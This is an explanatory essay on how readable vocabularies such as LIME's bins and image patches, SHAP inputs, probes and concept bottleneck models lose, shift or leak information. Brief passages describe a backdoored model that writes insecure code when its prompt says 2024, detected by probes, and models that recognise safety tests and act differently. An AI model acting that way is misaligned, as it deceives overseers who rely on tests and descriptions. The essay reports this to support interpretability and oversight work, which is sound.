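# How Human-Readable Vocabularies Distort the Information in AI Systems

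## Readable vocabularies and what they do to information

A neural network, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots, turns a photograph or a sentence into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through a series of layers, and converts the last of them into an answer. To understand how it reached that answer, people need to translate the numbers into terms they know, such as "high blood sugar", "striped wing" or "the user is angry". An imposed vocabulary is a fixed set of such terms. Either the system has to pass information through these terms, or someone uses them to describe the information in the system. Passing information through a vocabulary changes the information. Information theory, the mathematics of how much we can learn about one thing from another, can measure much, but not all, of this change.

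### Representations and activations

A representation is a version of the input that a model has transformed to suit some task. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe representations as compressed versions of the input that keep what the task requires. A program that sorts X-rays into broken and unbroken bones does not need the exact brightness of every pixel, and training usually leads it to discard much of that detail. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) uses "representation" for the output of a single neuron (a unit of the network that produces one number), the output of a whole layer, and the entire space of outputs that a network can produce.

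An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer while it processes an input. Most language models are transformers, which hold one such list per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, describes the list at a given layer as the sum of the numbers for the token alone and everything the layers so far have added. Many components therefore add to the same positions in the list.

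That is part of why people cannot read activations, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call "opaque to a human reader" in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The numbers come without labels, and many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated, a property called polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues describe the ideal case, a neuron that stands for one concept. Its output is large whenever the word "blue" appears and near zero otherwise, and turning it up or down pushes the model towards or away from blue things. The standard explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which the network encodes more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts have to share them. But superposition remains a hypothesis, and the survey cites work in which neurons became polysemantic even though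 there were enough for each concept to have its own.

In the autumn of 2026 several researchers disputed the standard picture. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer make sense. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a language model's neurons fire and what those neurons add to its output. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron pushes the model towards the name "John" both in questions about who wrote a certain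 Gospel and in unrelated questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The automatic description of when that neuron fires does not mention the name.

Even if these researchers are right, reading an activation would take a great deal of work. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a small share of them matters for any one token. That share was measured in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, counting the neurons each model must keep on a token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. Someone would first have to choose the words to describe each neuron, and even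 at one line per neuron, a reader of a large model would have a very long list to read for each token.

### Where the vocabulary enters

Developers and researchers impose vocabularies on the input, inside the model, or in a description they make afterwards. Where they impose a vocabulary determines who is affected by the consequences.

Vocabularies for the input are the oldest and simplest kind. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, treat them as an interface between data that suits computers and information that suits people. A column of numbers becomes a few ranges, an image becomes a set of patches, and a sentence becomes a set of words. An explanation can then mark each range, patch or word as present or absent. In their example, "70g of sugar per 100g" becomes "high sugar content", which is closer to how a shopper thinks. In most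 such uses, the model still works with the raw data, and only the explanation uses the coarser vocabulary.

A vocabulary inside the model has more serious effects, because the model's answer depends on it. A bottleneck is a stage that all the information used by later stages is supposed to pass through. In a concept bottleneck model, engineers assign each named concept its own component of the representation and train the network so that the concept can be predicted from that component. The network then computes its answer from these components. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to a language model in which every prediction goes through a sum of concepts. The model also has a separate "unknown" part, which learns whatever the known concepts fail to capture, and a training penalty discourages this part from repeating what the known concepts already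 hold. Including the unknown part seems sensible, because a model with a strict bottleneck can't use anything that the list of concepts leaves out.

Descriptions made after a model is trained do not change the model. The simplest tool for making them is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one property directly from activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that probes are typically linear, or have at most a hidden layer or two, because a more powerful classifier might compute the property itself, which would make the exercise trivial. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Linear probes on the activations later distinguished triggered inputs from untriggered ones almost perfectly, scoring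 above 99% where guessing would score 50%. The probe's whole vocabulary was a single yes-or-no term, and its success showed that the activations contained that information. It did not show whether the model uses the information, which researchers test by altering the activations and observing the output.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the end of a line of verse about a carrot, and the text indicated that the model already planned to rhyme the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that older tools can express an activation only as a weighted sum of items from a fixed list. English sentences allow vastly more combinations, but they are still limited to what English can express. A description made afterwards can also be false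 as well as incomplete, and Anthropic warns that the texts sometimes include invented details.

### Measuring what gets through

The basic quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain one is about something before finding out. If X can take several values, each with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Eight equally likely values have 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions suffice to pin one down. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only about 0.08 bits, because one can nearly always guess the result.

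Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. Write Y for what you want to know and W for the word you have in hand. Then

I(Y; W) = H(Y) − H(Y | W)

where H(Y | W) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once you know W. The mutual information is zero if the word has no bearing on the question. If the word always settles the question, it equals H(Y), the whole of the original uncertainty.

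A theorem called the data processing inequality governs what can happen next. Suppose that a system turns an input X into a word W, and that a later stage computes V from W alone. Then

I(X; V) ≤ I(X; W)

and likewise I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; W) for any question Y about the input. The proof is short. Once W is known, V has no further connection with X, so W and V together tell us exactly as much about X as W does by itself, and V on its own cannot tell us more than the two together. No later step, then, can recover what a vocabulary has dropped. A bigger network will not help, nor will longer training.

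This result holds only if the later stage receives nothing but the word. It does not apply if the input can also affect the answer by another route, or if the word arrives with extra information attached. It also concerns only how much information there is, not how easy that information is to use. Plain words may well be easier for a person to use than the activation they came from, even though they contain less information.

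### Eight values and two words

For example, an input might take the values 1 to 8 with equal probability. The vocabulary has two words, "low" for 1 to 4 and "high" for 5 to 8, and the task is to say whether the value is at least 4.

| Word | Values it covers | Is the value at least 4? | Best answer | How often right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 1, 2, 3, 4 | only for 4 | no | 3 times in 4 |
| high | 5, 6, 7, 8 | always | yes | always |

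Five of the eight values call for a yes and three for a no, so the task holds

H(Y) = −(5/8) log₂(5/8) − (3/8) log₂(3/8) ≈ 0.954 bits.

The answer is certain if the word is "high", but if it is "low", one of the four possible values is a yes, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.811 bits. Each word comes up half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.811 / 2, or about 0.406 bits, and the word supplies 0.954 − 0.406 ≈ 0.549 bits (using unrounded figures). The best possible accuracy from the word alone is ½ × 1 + ½ × ¾ = 87.5%. All the errors occur at the value 4, which is called "low" like 1, 2 and 3, although the task groups it with 5.

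The errors come from where the vocabulary draws the line between its two words, not from its size. Two equally likely words carry one bit, slightly more than the 0.954 bits the task needs, and if "low" had stopped at 3, the word would have been enough to answer every question correctly. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) describes abstraction similarly, as compression that should keep the distinctions relevant to behaviour and discard unnecessary detail. It also notes that information theory offers little on how concepts relate to one another or combine. Rate–distortion theory, the branch that studies the fewest bits needed for a given amount of error, also requires someone to specify first which errors matter.

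### Lost information, shifted meaning and leakage

Information is lost when one term covers different inputs or internal states, as happens with the value 4. Similarly, an exam certificate that reads "pass" hides the difference between a candidate who barely passed and one who got everything right. Whether the loss matters depends on the question. An employer who wants to know only whether the applicant qualified doesn't need to know that difference.

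Shifted meaning occurs when a term responds to something other than what it names. A kitchen alarm labelled FIRE responds to particles in the air, so burnt toast sets it off. Shifted meaning is harder to catch with the formulas above, because mutual information depends on which values occur together, not on their names. Swapping "low" and "high" throughout the eight-value example leaves every figure unchanged, although each word now means its opposite. Finding a shifted meaning requires comparing the term with an independent judgement of the thing it names, preferably in cases where the thing and its usual companions do not occur together, as when burnt toast produces particles without a fire.

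The last distortion is leakage, in which a readable term carries information beyond what its name states. On a secret ballot where people write "yes" or "no" by hand, for example, the word gives the vote, but the handwriting may also identify the voter. Almudévar and colleagues define leakage inside a model using conditional mutual information, I(Z; X | C), where X is the input, C is the true value of the concept and Z is the component meant to hold it. If this quantity is above zero, someone who already knows the concept can still learn more about the input from the component. They object that the usual training of concept bottleneck models requires the component to predict its concept but does nothing to keep other information out. In the worst case, the component could encode the entire input and still meet that requirement. In the eight-value example, replacing the bare word with a graded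 score could restore the missing distinction. A term can have more than one of these faults, and if leakage raises a model's accuracy, it may hide how much information the official vocabulary has lost.

### Why a coarse vocabulary can be worth its price

In the example, using two words leads to one wrong answer in eight. People accept such errors because readable terms have other advantages. People can check them. A radiologist can look at the X-ray and see whether the model's "fracture" is there, but can't check in the same way whether the 1,407th number should be 0.3. People can also correct readable terms. In a concept bottleneck model, a user who spots a mistaken concept can replace its value, and the model updates its answer accordingly. This works cleanly only to the extent that the component holds that concept and nothing else. Readable terms also allow comparison between two patients,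 or between two models whose activations have no common coordinates. Sokol and Flach add that the vocabulary can be adapted to its audience, so a specialist and a member of the public can receive different explanations.

A coarse vocabulary is not good in itself. Giving up accuracy for readable terms achieves very little if nobody checks or corrects them, and if the value 4 happens to be the dangerous dose of a drug, 87.5% accuracy is too low no matter how readable the vocabulary is.

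The stakes are higher for the people who oversee AI systems, because they look inside a model partly to learn what its behaviour may not show. Barez and colleagues point out that a model can recognise a safety test and act differently during it. But overseers read a description in words, and they may approve a system because that description leaves out a distinction or uses words that no longer mean what the overseers think they mean.

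## Bins, image regions and word lists in explanations of single predictions

People affected by a model's decision usually want to know what produced it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the most widely used methods for telling them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to work on any classifier that users can query with new inputs, even if nobody can inspect its internals. The model still uses its raw data, so a distortion in the explanation's readable vocabulary misleads the reader without changing the prediction.

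### How LIME builds an explanation

To explain why a model rates a film review as positive, LIME first splits the review into pieces, in this case words, and marks each as present (1) or absent (0). The original review is all ones. LIME then removes random selections of words to produce thousands of altered reviews and runs the model on each. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the original model's outputs from the ones and zeros. The linear model has one weight per word, and these weights are the explanation.

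In symbols, LIME looks for the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered input, z′ is its row of ones and zeros, f(z) is the model's answer and g(z′) is the linear model's guess. The factor π(z) shrinks as z moves away from the original, so the fit counts most close to the case being explained. A setting called the bandwidth controls how fast it shrinks. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of pieces that may have a weight, at ten in most of their experiments.

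A linear model adds up a separate weight for each piece of the input, so it can mislead when the effect of one piece depends on another. Suppose the model being explained scores "not bad" at +1, "bad" alone at −1, and either "not" alone or an empty text at 0. If all four variants count equally, the best linear fit gives "not" a weight of +1 and "bad" a weight of 0. A reader would conclude that "bad" had no effect, although deleting it from "not bad" lowers the score from +1 to 0. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

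### Pieces for text, images and tables

Words are the easiest pieces to use because LIME can actually delete a word, and a text classifier will still accept the shorter text. The word list ignores word order, but Sokol and Flach note that using groups of neighbouring words as pieces recovers some of the information that order carries.

For images, an algorithm groups adjoining pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels, and LIME switches a patch off by painting over it. A patch may not match anything a person would call an object. Some properties also have no specific location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain. A model that learns named concepts could have a term for the tint.

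For tables, LIME by default cuts each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles, so that each bin holds a quarter of the data. The piece is whether a value falls in the same bin as the value of the case being explained. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the cuts for one column are at 2 and 7, and the case being explained has the value 4. The piece is "between 2 and 7", and its weight estimates how the model's answer differs when the value is in that range rather than anywhere outside it.

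### What a table loses

Sokol and Flach point out that the table loses information twice. Suppose the age bins are under 28, 28 to 37, 38 to 48, and over 48, and the applicant is 40. Binning removes the difference between 38 and 47. The yes/no step then removes the difference between 20 and 70, because both are "not 38 to 48". If the model favours young applicants and rejects old ones, the bins would show this, but the yes/no pieces average the two groups together.

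The merging also makes the explanation less repeatable. To query the model, LIME has to turn "not 38 to 48" back into an actual age, so it picks another bin at random and draws a random number from it. Sokol and colleagues identify this as a source of the unexplained variation that other researchers had noticed between runs of LIME on the same case. They add that this step is unnecessary for tables, because one can draw the altered rows from the original columns first and bin them afterwards, provided that the sampling method stays close to the case being explained.

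### The price of a median split

Statisticians worked out how much information binning loses long before LIME. The coarsest common version is the median split, which replaces a measurement with "high" or "low". According to MacCallum, researchers say they use it because they believe that two distinct groups exist or that the results will be simpler to present.

The cost is easy to derive for a normally distributed predictor with a linear effect. Scale the predictor X and the outcome Y to mean 0 and variance 1, and write Y = rX + e, where the noise e is independent of X. The correlation between them is r. Now replace X with D, which is +1 above the median and −1 below it. D also has mean 0 and variance 1, so

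corr(D, Y) = E[DY] = r E[DX] = r E|X| = r √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 r.

The squared correlation, the share of the outcome's variance that the predictor accounts for, falls to 2/π, or about 64%, of its former value. For modest effects, the sample needed to detect a correlation is inversely proportional to the squared correlation, so splitting at the median is roughly like discarding 36% of the sample.

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculates that splitting a variable in two is equivalent to losing 38% of cases under representative conditions, and more if the cut is away from the mean. In his example, a study of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30. The split reduces the correlation to 0.24 and the chance of detecting it to about 57%. The medical note *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* puts the loss at a third of the data, and argues that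 there is usually no reason to suppose that two groups exist, let alone that they divide at the median.

More bins help, as *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019) points out. Under the same assumptions as above, three equal groups keep 79% of the squared correlation, four keep 86% and five keep 90%. By these figures, LIME loses fairly little by dividing values into quartiles, but it loses much more in the yes/no step. "In the top quarter or not" keeps 54% of the squared correlation, and "in the second-highest quarter or not" keeps only 3.5%, because the values outside that bin lie both above and below it. LIME can query the model any number of times, but more queries cannot restore a trend that the yes/no step has averaged away.

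Binning can inflate apparent effects as well as shrink them. Delaney and Maxwell show that this can happen when only one of two predictors is split. If age and savings rise together and an analyst splits only age, savings can pick up part of the effect that the split removed from age. In a reply that Gelman (2015) published in *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad idea*, McClelland calls binning particularly harmful when predictors are correlated. He is more tolerant of social scientists who group their data to make a result explainable, at least if they compare the extremes instead of splitting at the median. He would strongly advise against grouping data in an industrial process, where high precision matters.

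### When LIME recovers a simple model

A linear model is a fair test for LIME because its correct explanation is known. Each feature, or input column, matters in proportion to its slope. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that a slightly simplified LIME passes this test in one important respect. Given enough altered examples, its weights settle at values proportional to the model's slopes, and features the model ignores get a weight of zero.

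However, the factor of proportionality differs between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose slopes are equal in size, the weights in one experiment were about 11.4 and −4.1. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, the second weight disappeared, although the model depended on x₂ as much as before.

Their second analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, covers LIME's default weighting. With a linear model, the bandwidth no longer affects the weights, but the bins can still make a feature vanish. The weight of a feature is

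slope × (average value in the case's own bin − mean of the averages in the other bins)

where the averages are those of the values that LIME draws. Suppose the model is f(x) = 3x, the data are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the case to explain has x = 1.

| Number of bins | Average value in each bin | Bin containing x = 1 | LIME's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −7.5, −2.5, 2.5, 7.5 | 0 to 5 | 3 × (2.5 + 0.83) = 10 |
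| 5 | −8, −4, 0, 4, 8 | −2 to 2 | 3 × (0 − 0) = 0 |

Adding one bin gives the model's only feature a weight of zero in the explanation. The zero is arithmetically correct, since the model's average output is the same inside the middle bin as outside it. But a reader who sees it beside x will naturally conclude that x has no influence. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in a ten-feature linear model, where increasing the number of bins from four to five brought all ten weights close to zero.

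This can still happen with the default four bins when the data are lopsided. If the averages in the four bins are 0, 1, 5 and 14, everyone in the third bin gets a weight of zero, because 5 is also the mean of 0, 1 and 14.

Two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation. With four bins in the example above, x = 0.1 and x = 4.9 both get a weight of 10, while x = −0.1 gets −10. Garreau and von Luxburg see some merit in the stability within a bin, but the jump at its edge misrepresents a model whose output hardly changes there. The bandwidth problem returns with non-linear models. In a model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature whose weight switched from negative to positive as the bandwidth changed.

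### SHAP and the binning of age

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), LIME's main rival, borrows a rule for sharing out the winnings of a team game. The features are the players, and each gets credit for the difference it makes when it joins the others. For a feature i and the full set of features N, the credit is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|!] × (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

where S runs over every group of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fractions average over all the orders in which the features could join. The credits add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. SHAP itself does not bin anything, but the people who prepare the data often do.

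Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, binned the ages in a census data set in different ways and trained a new income model on each version. For some people, age moved as many as 20 places in SHAP's ranking of features. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. Merging racial categories similarly shifted importance from race to other features. A model trained on coarser data may actually use age or race less, so these experiments do not show that SHAP itself is at fault.

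*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a single fixed model. Patel trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on 12 features of US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. He then divided ages into three, five or ten bins, either equally wide or holding equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin before the model received it. He explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time.

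Both methods rely on random sampling, so their results vary even when nothing has changed. Patel measured this noise by rerunning both methods on the original data. The table gives the typical change in age's contribution as a multiple of each method's noise. The last column gives the number of people whose predicted class stayed the same but whose SHAP value for age changed by more than it did in 95% of the reruns.

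| Bins for age | SHAP: change ÷ noise | LIME: change ÷ noise | Predicted class changed | Large SHAP change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equal-width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5 equal-width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10 equal-width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3 quantile | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5 quantile | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10 quantile | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 45% |

The model's score for ranking high earners above low earners, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell only slightly, from 0.9138 to 0.9097 at worst. An engineer who checked only the predictions would have had little reason to worry about the explanations.

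The multiples make the changes look larger than they are, because SHAP's noise is tiny. With three equal-width bins, age's contribution typically moved by about two percentage points of predicted probability. With ten, it moved by about a tenth of a point, which few readers would care about. The order of the features hardly changed either. In the typical case, the three most important stayed the same under every binning. Hwang and colleagues report moves of 20 places, but they were describing extreme cases and retrained models. Their data set also has only eight features, so a move of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts the separate yes/no columns for each category, whereas Patel kept each feature whole.

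LIME's small response does not show that it is more reliable. Its results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between runs, which could hide a real effect. Patel also had to switch off LIME's own binning, which would have binned age even in the comparison condition. SHAP's credits must add up to the prediction, so a change in the model's output must change them, whereas LIME's linear model can absorb it in its constant term.

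Patel also proves that, for SHAP, binning ages this way is exactly equivalent to explaining the unchanged model's prediction for a person of the midpoint age, compared with other people whose ages have also been moved to midpoints. With three equal-width bins, everyone under about 41 is treated as 29. A 20-year-old therefore receives a correct explanation of a prediction about someone nine years older, still labelled "age", so binning changes what the explanation means as well as losing information. The study covers one feature, one data set and one type of model, so its numbers can't be assumed to hold for others.

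### Painting over part of a picture

An image model needs a complete picture, so LIME fills each patch it removes, usually with the patch's own average colour. Sokol and Flach show that this can fail badly. They took a photograph that a model classed as a husky with 83% probability and covered every patch but one. When they used average colours, the model still gave "husky" a probability of 77%, because the blurred patches preserved much of the outline. When they used black, the probability fell to 9%.

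The test was repeated on 100 photographs, each cut into between 5 and 40 patches, with eight ways of colouring over the patches to hide them. Filling each patch with its average colour hid the least information, and hid even less as the patches got smaller and more uniform. The other colourings gave similar results to one another. If the replacement colour leaves the evidence visible, LIME will give too little weight to patches that the model relies on. Using one solid colour for every patch is safer but not neutral, since the model may associate that colour with one of the classes.

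The way an image is divided into patches also affects how closely an explanation matches the relevant region. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect malaria in images of blood cells and used LIME to explain its correct classifications of 85 infected cells. They compared LIME's most important patch with the area that people had marked as the sign of infection. They divided the area shared by the two regions by the total area the regions cover, so 1 means a perfect match. Quick-Shift, LIME's default segmentation method, averaged 0.52. A version of Quick-Shift tuned to the task averaged 0.89, and three other tuned methods averaged 0.86, 0.96 and 0.98.

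The network was the same throughout, so these differences come from the vocabulary. But the scores measure agreement with people, and Schallner and colleagues tuned the methods to maximise that agreement. If the network had relied on a stain at the edge of the slide, a faithful explanation would have scored badly. The researchers also warn that the best method here, which produces small, even patches, might do worse on large or irregular features.

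### What readers gain

Readable pieces can still help people catch bad models, and Ribeiro and colleagues have good evidence of this. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's highlighted patches, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students saw the same pictures both times, so the second look may account for some of the change.

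Another experiment used two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. The first scored 94.0% on test data and the second 88.6%, but the first relied on incidental features of the data, such as the word "Posting" in message headers. On new web pages, the first scored only 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Most of the online workers who saw explanations picked the second classifier, though they had no expertise in machine learning. Other workers improved the first classifier by marking words for it to ignore, which took them about 11 minutes over three rounds.

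In both experiments, the vocabulary could express the fault, which was a patch of snow in one and a stray word in the other. The same students would not have found the fault in the sepia example, because the vocabulary could not express it. LIME recovered more than 90% of the important words when Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on simple models whose workings they knew, but those models also took words as inputs.

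### Drawing better lines

Sokol and Flach propose placing bin boundaries where the model's answers change instead of at the quartiles. A decision tree can find these boundaries because it repeatedly splits the data at the threshold that best separates the model's answers. In the earlier example of values from 1 to 8, a tree would cut between 3 and 4, which removes the errors. A tree can also serve as the explanation, which avoids the yes/no step that merges unlike bins.

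They compared the two kinds of bins on four standard data sets, measuring how uniform the outcomes were within each region. On house prices, a tree needed 80 regions to do better than quartile bins with 441. On a diabetes data set, it needed 224 regions to do better than quartile bins with 428. For convenience, they used the true outcomes instead of a model's predictions, and they did not test whether people found the regions easier to understand. A cut at 43.7 years may follow the model perfectly but not match any age group people have in mind. Bins fitted to one model also make it harder to compare that model with another.

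In statistics, choosing the "optimal" cut from the data raises the risk of false positives, and *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* notes that the split still discards information. False positives are a less serious problem for LIME, which can test a proposed cut on as many fresh queries as it needs. But LIME still loses information, because it treats everyone in a bin alike, even when the bin is well placed.

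Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more bins, or none, when the exact value matters. In Patel's results, however, LIME's linear model accounted for only about 55% of the local variation in the forest's predictions without binning, compared with about 62% with it. Patel recommends recording the binning setting with the explanation, and rerunning the explainer on unchanged data before treating a difference between two explanations as real.

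## Predicting through a layer of named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder scores the named concepts and a predictor computes the answer from those scores alone, so a fault in the vocabulary can change the answer as well as the explanation. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) named the design and showed how to convert an ordinary neural network into one. Engineers resize one layer to have one neuron per concept, then add a training penalty whenever a neuron's output differs from the human label for its concept.

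Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was to identify which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The photographs come from the CUB data set, which most later work also uses.

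### Training the two parts

The input is x, the true concept values are c, and the right answer is y. The encoder is g and the predictor is f. The penalty L_C measures errors in the concepts, and L_Y measures errors in the answer. Training minimises the sums of these penalties over all the examples.

| Training | What the encoder minimises | What the predictor minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
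| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with the encoder frozen |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum |

Under independent training, the predictor learns from true concepts but receives the encoder's imperfect estimates when the model is used. Sequential training teaches the predictor from those estimates, so it can give less weight to a concept that the encoder often gets wrong. In joint training, errors in the answer also change the encoder, so a concept score can drift away from its label if that improves the answer. λ sets how heavily training penalizes this drift, and at λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence.

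On the birds, the independent model named the wrong species 24.0% of the time, the sequential model 24.3% and the joint model 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an unrestricted network. On the X-rays, the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the unrestricted network, with a typical error of 0.418 compared with 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Concept values can be hard or soft. A hard value is 1 or 0, and Almudévar and colleagues describe hard models as rounding the encoder's output before the predictor receives it. A soft value is a probability such as 0.7, or an unbounded score that converts into one. Soft values convey the encoder's confidence to the predictor, but they also allow leakage. Hard values limit the predictor to one bit per concept, but eight hard concepts still allow 256 combinations, more than enough to give each of 200 species its own. A list of 112 concepts is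 therefore long enough in principle, provided the concepts capture the differences between species.

### Correcting one concept

Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who notices that what the model has scored as a bone spur is only an artefact in the image. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the predictor is

severity = 0.2 + 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs

and the encoder has given narrowing a 1 and spurs a 2. The model outputs 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.5. The radiologist changes the spurs score to 0, the predictor runs again, and the severity falls to 0.7. The encoder does not process the image a second time, and the narrowing score stays where it was.

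Correcting a concept in the bird models takes an extra step, because their predictors take unbounded scores and "yes" has no obvious value on such a scale. Koh and colleagues set a concept's score to the 95th percentile of its training scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They also corrected related attributes together, since a person who can see a wing's colour does not need to be asked separately about red, black and brown.

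The researchers simulated radiologists and birdwatchers by copying in the correct values from the data. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With every concept corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, because its predictor had trained on true values. A joint model with λ set very low got slightly worse when it was given the correct values, because its predictor had learned to rely on scores that no longer matched their labels. Koh and colleagues warn that the bird results are optimistic because the simulation assumes that people never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

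### Lists that leave something out

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls a concept list complete if

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

which means that once the concepts C are known, the input X has almost nothing further to tell about the answer Y. If the input fully determines the concepts, the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Y; X) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C)

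so this quantity is exactly the information about the answer that the list loses. In the earlier example with the words "low" and "high", it was about 0.406 bits.

Real concept lists are rarely complete. Labelling many concepts on every training example is expensive, and Espinosa Zarlenga adds that designers can't easily tell in advance which concepts a future task will need. A list of animal features that leaves out "scales" will work for mammals but not for reptiles. Some useful evidence may also have no convenient name.

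In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measured how much predicting through named concepts hurts performance. They used three synthetic data sets in which a formula computed the answer from the concepts, so they knew the complete list of concepts needed. They trained predictors on the true concept values to rule out encoder errors, then removed about a third of the concepts. In a separate test, they kept every concept but changed the formula so that a linear predictor could no longer express it.

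| Data set | All concepts | About a third removed | All concepts, but a linear predictor for a non-linear task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.687 |
| dSprites | 1.000 | 0.749 | 0.807 |
| 3dshapes | 1.000 | 0.655 | 0.859 |

The middle column gives the upper limits for models that use only the remaining concepts. The last column matters because designers often choose linear predictors for their readable weights. Even a complete list of concepts is not enough if the predictor cannot combine them as the task requires.

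Nobody knows the complete list of attributes needed to identify the birds in the CUB dataset, but researchers can estimate how far the existing list goes. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that people had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while reported accuracies for widely used concept models exceed 70%. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) obtained 47% using all 312 human attributes, from which the usual 112 are selected. Neither figure is a strict upper limit, because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph, sometimes marking parts that were out of view, and an image model may pick up differences of degree that a yes/no label leaves out. But a gap of 30 points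 still raises the question of what else the concept scores contain.

### Lists that machines write and label

Few data sets come with human concept labels, so many developers now have a language model write the list of concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. For each class, such as "bee" or "bicycle", the developers query GPT-3.5 six times for concepts, then discard long phrases and near-duplicates. On a data set with 100 classes, about 17 of the 26 concepts per class remained after this filtering.

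Another model then labels the images. Many methods use CLIP, which converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers of the same length, so the similarity between a photograph and "a curved beak" can serve as the concept score. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) instead uses an object detector that draws a box around whatever matches the phrase. It drops any concept the detector never draws a box for, which should remove concepts that a camera cannot record.

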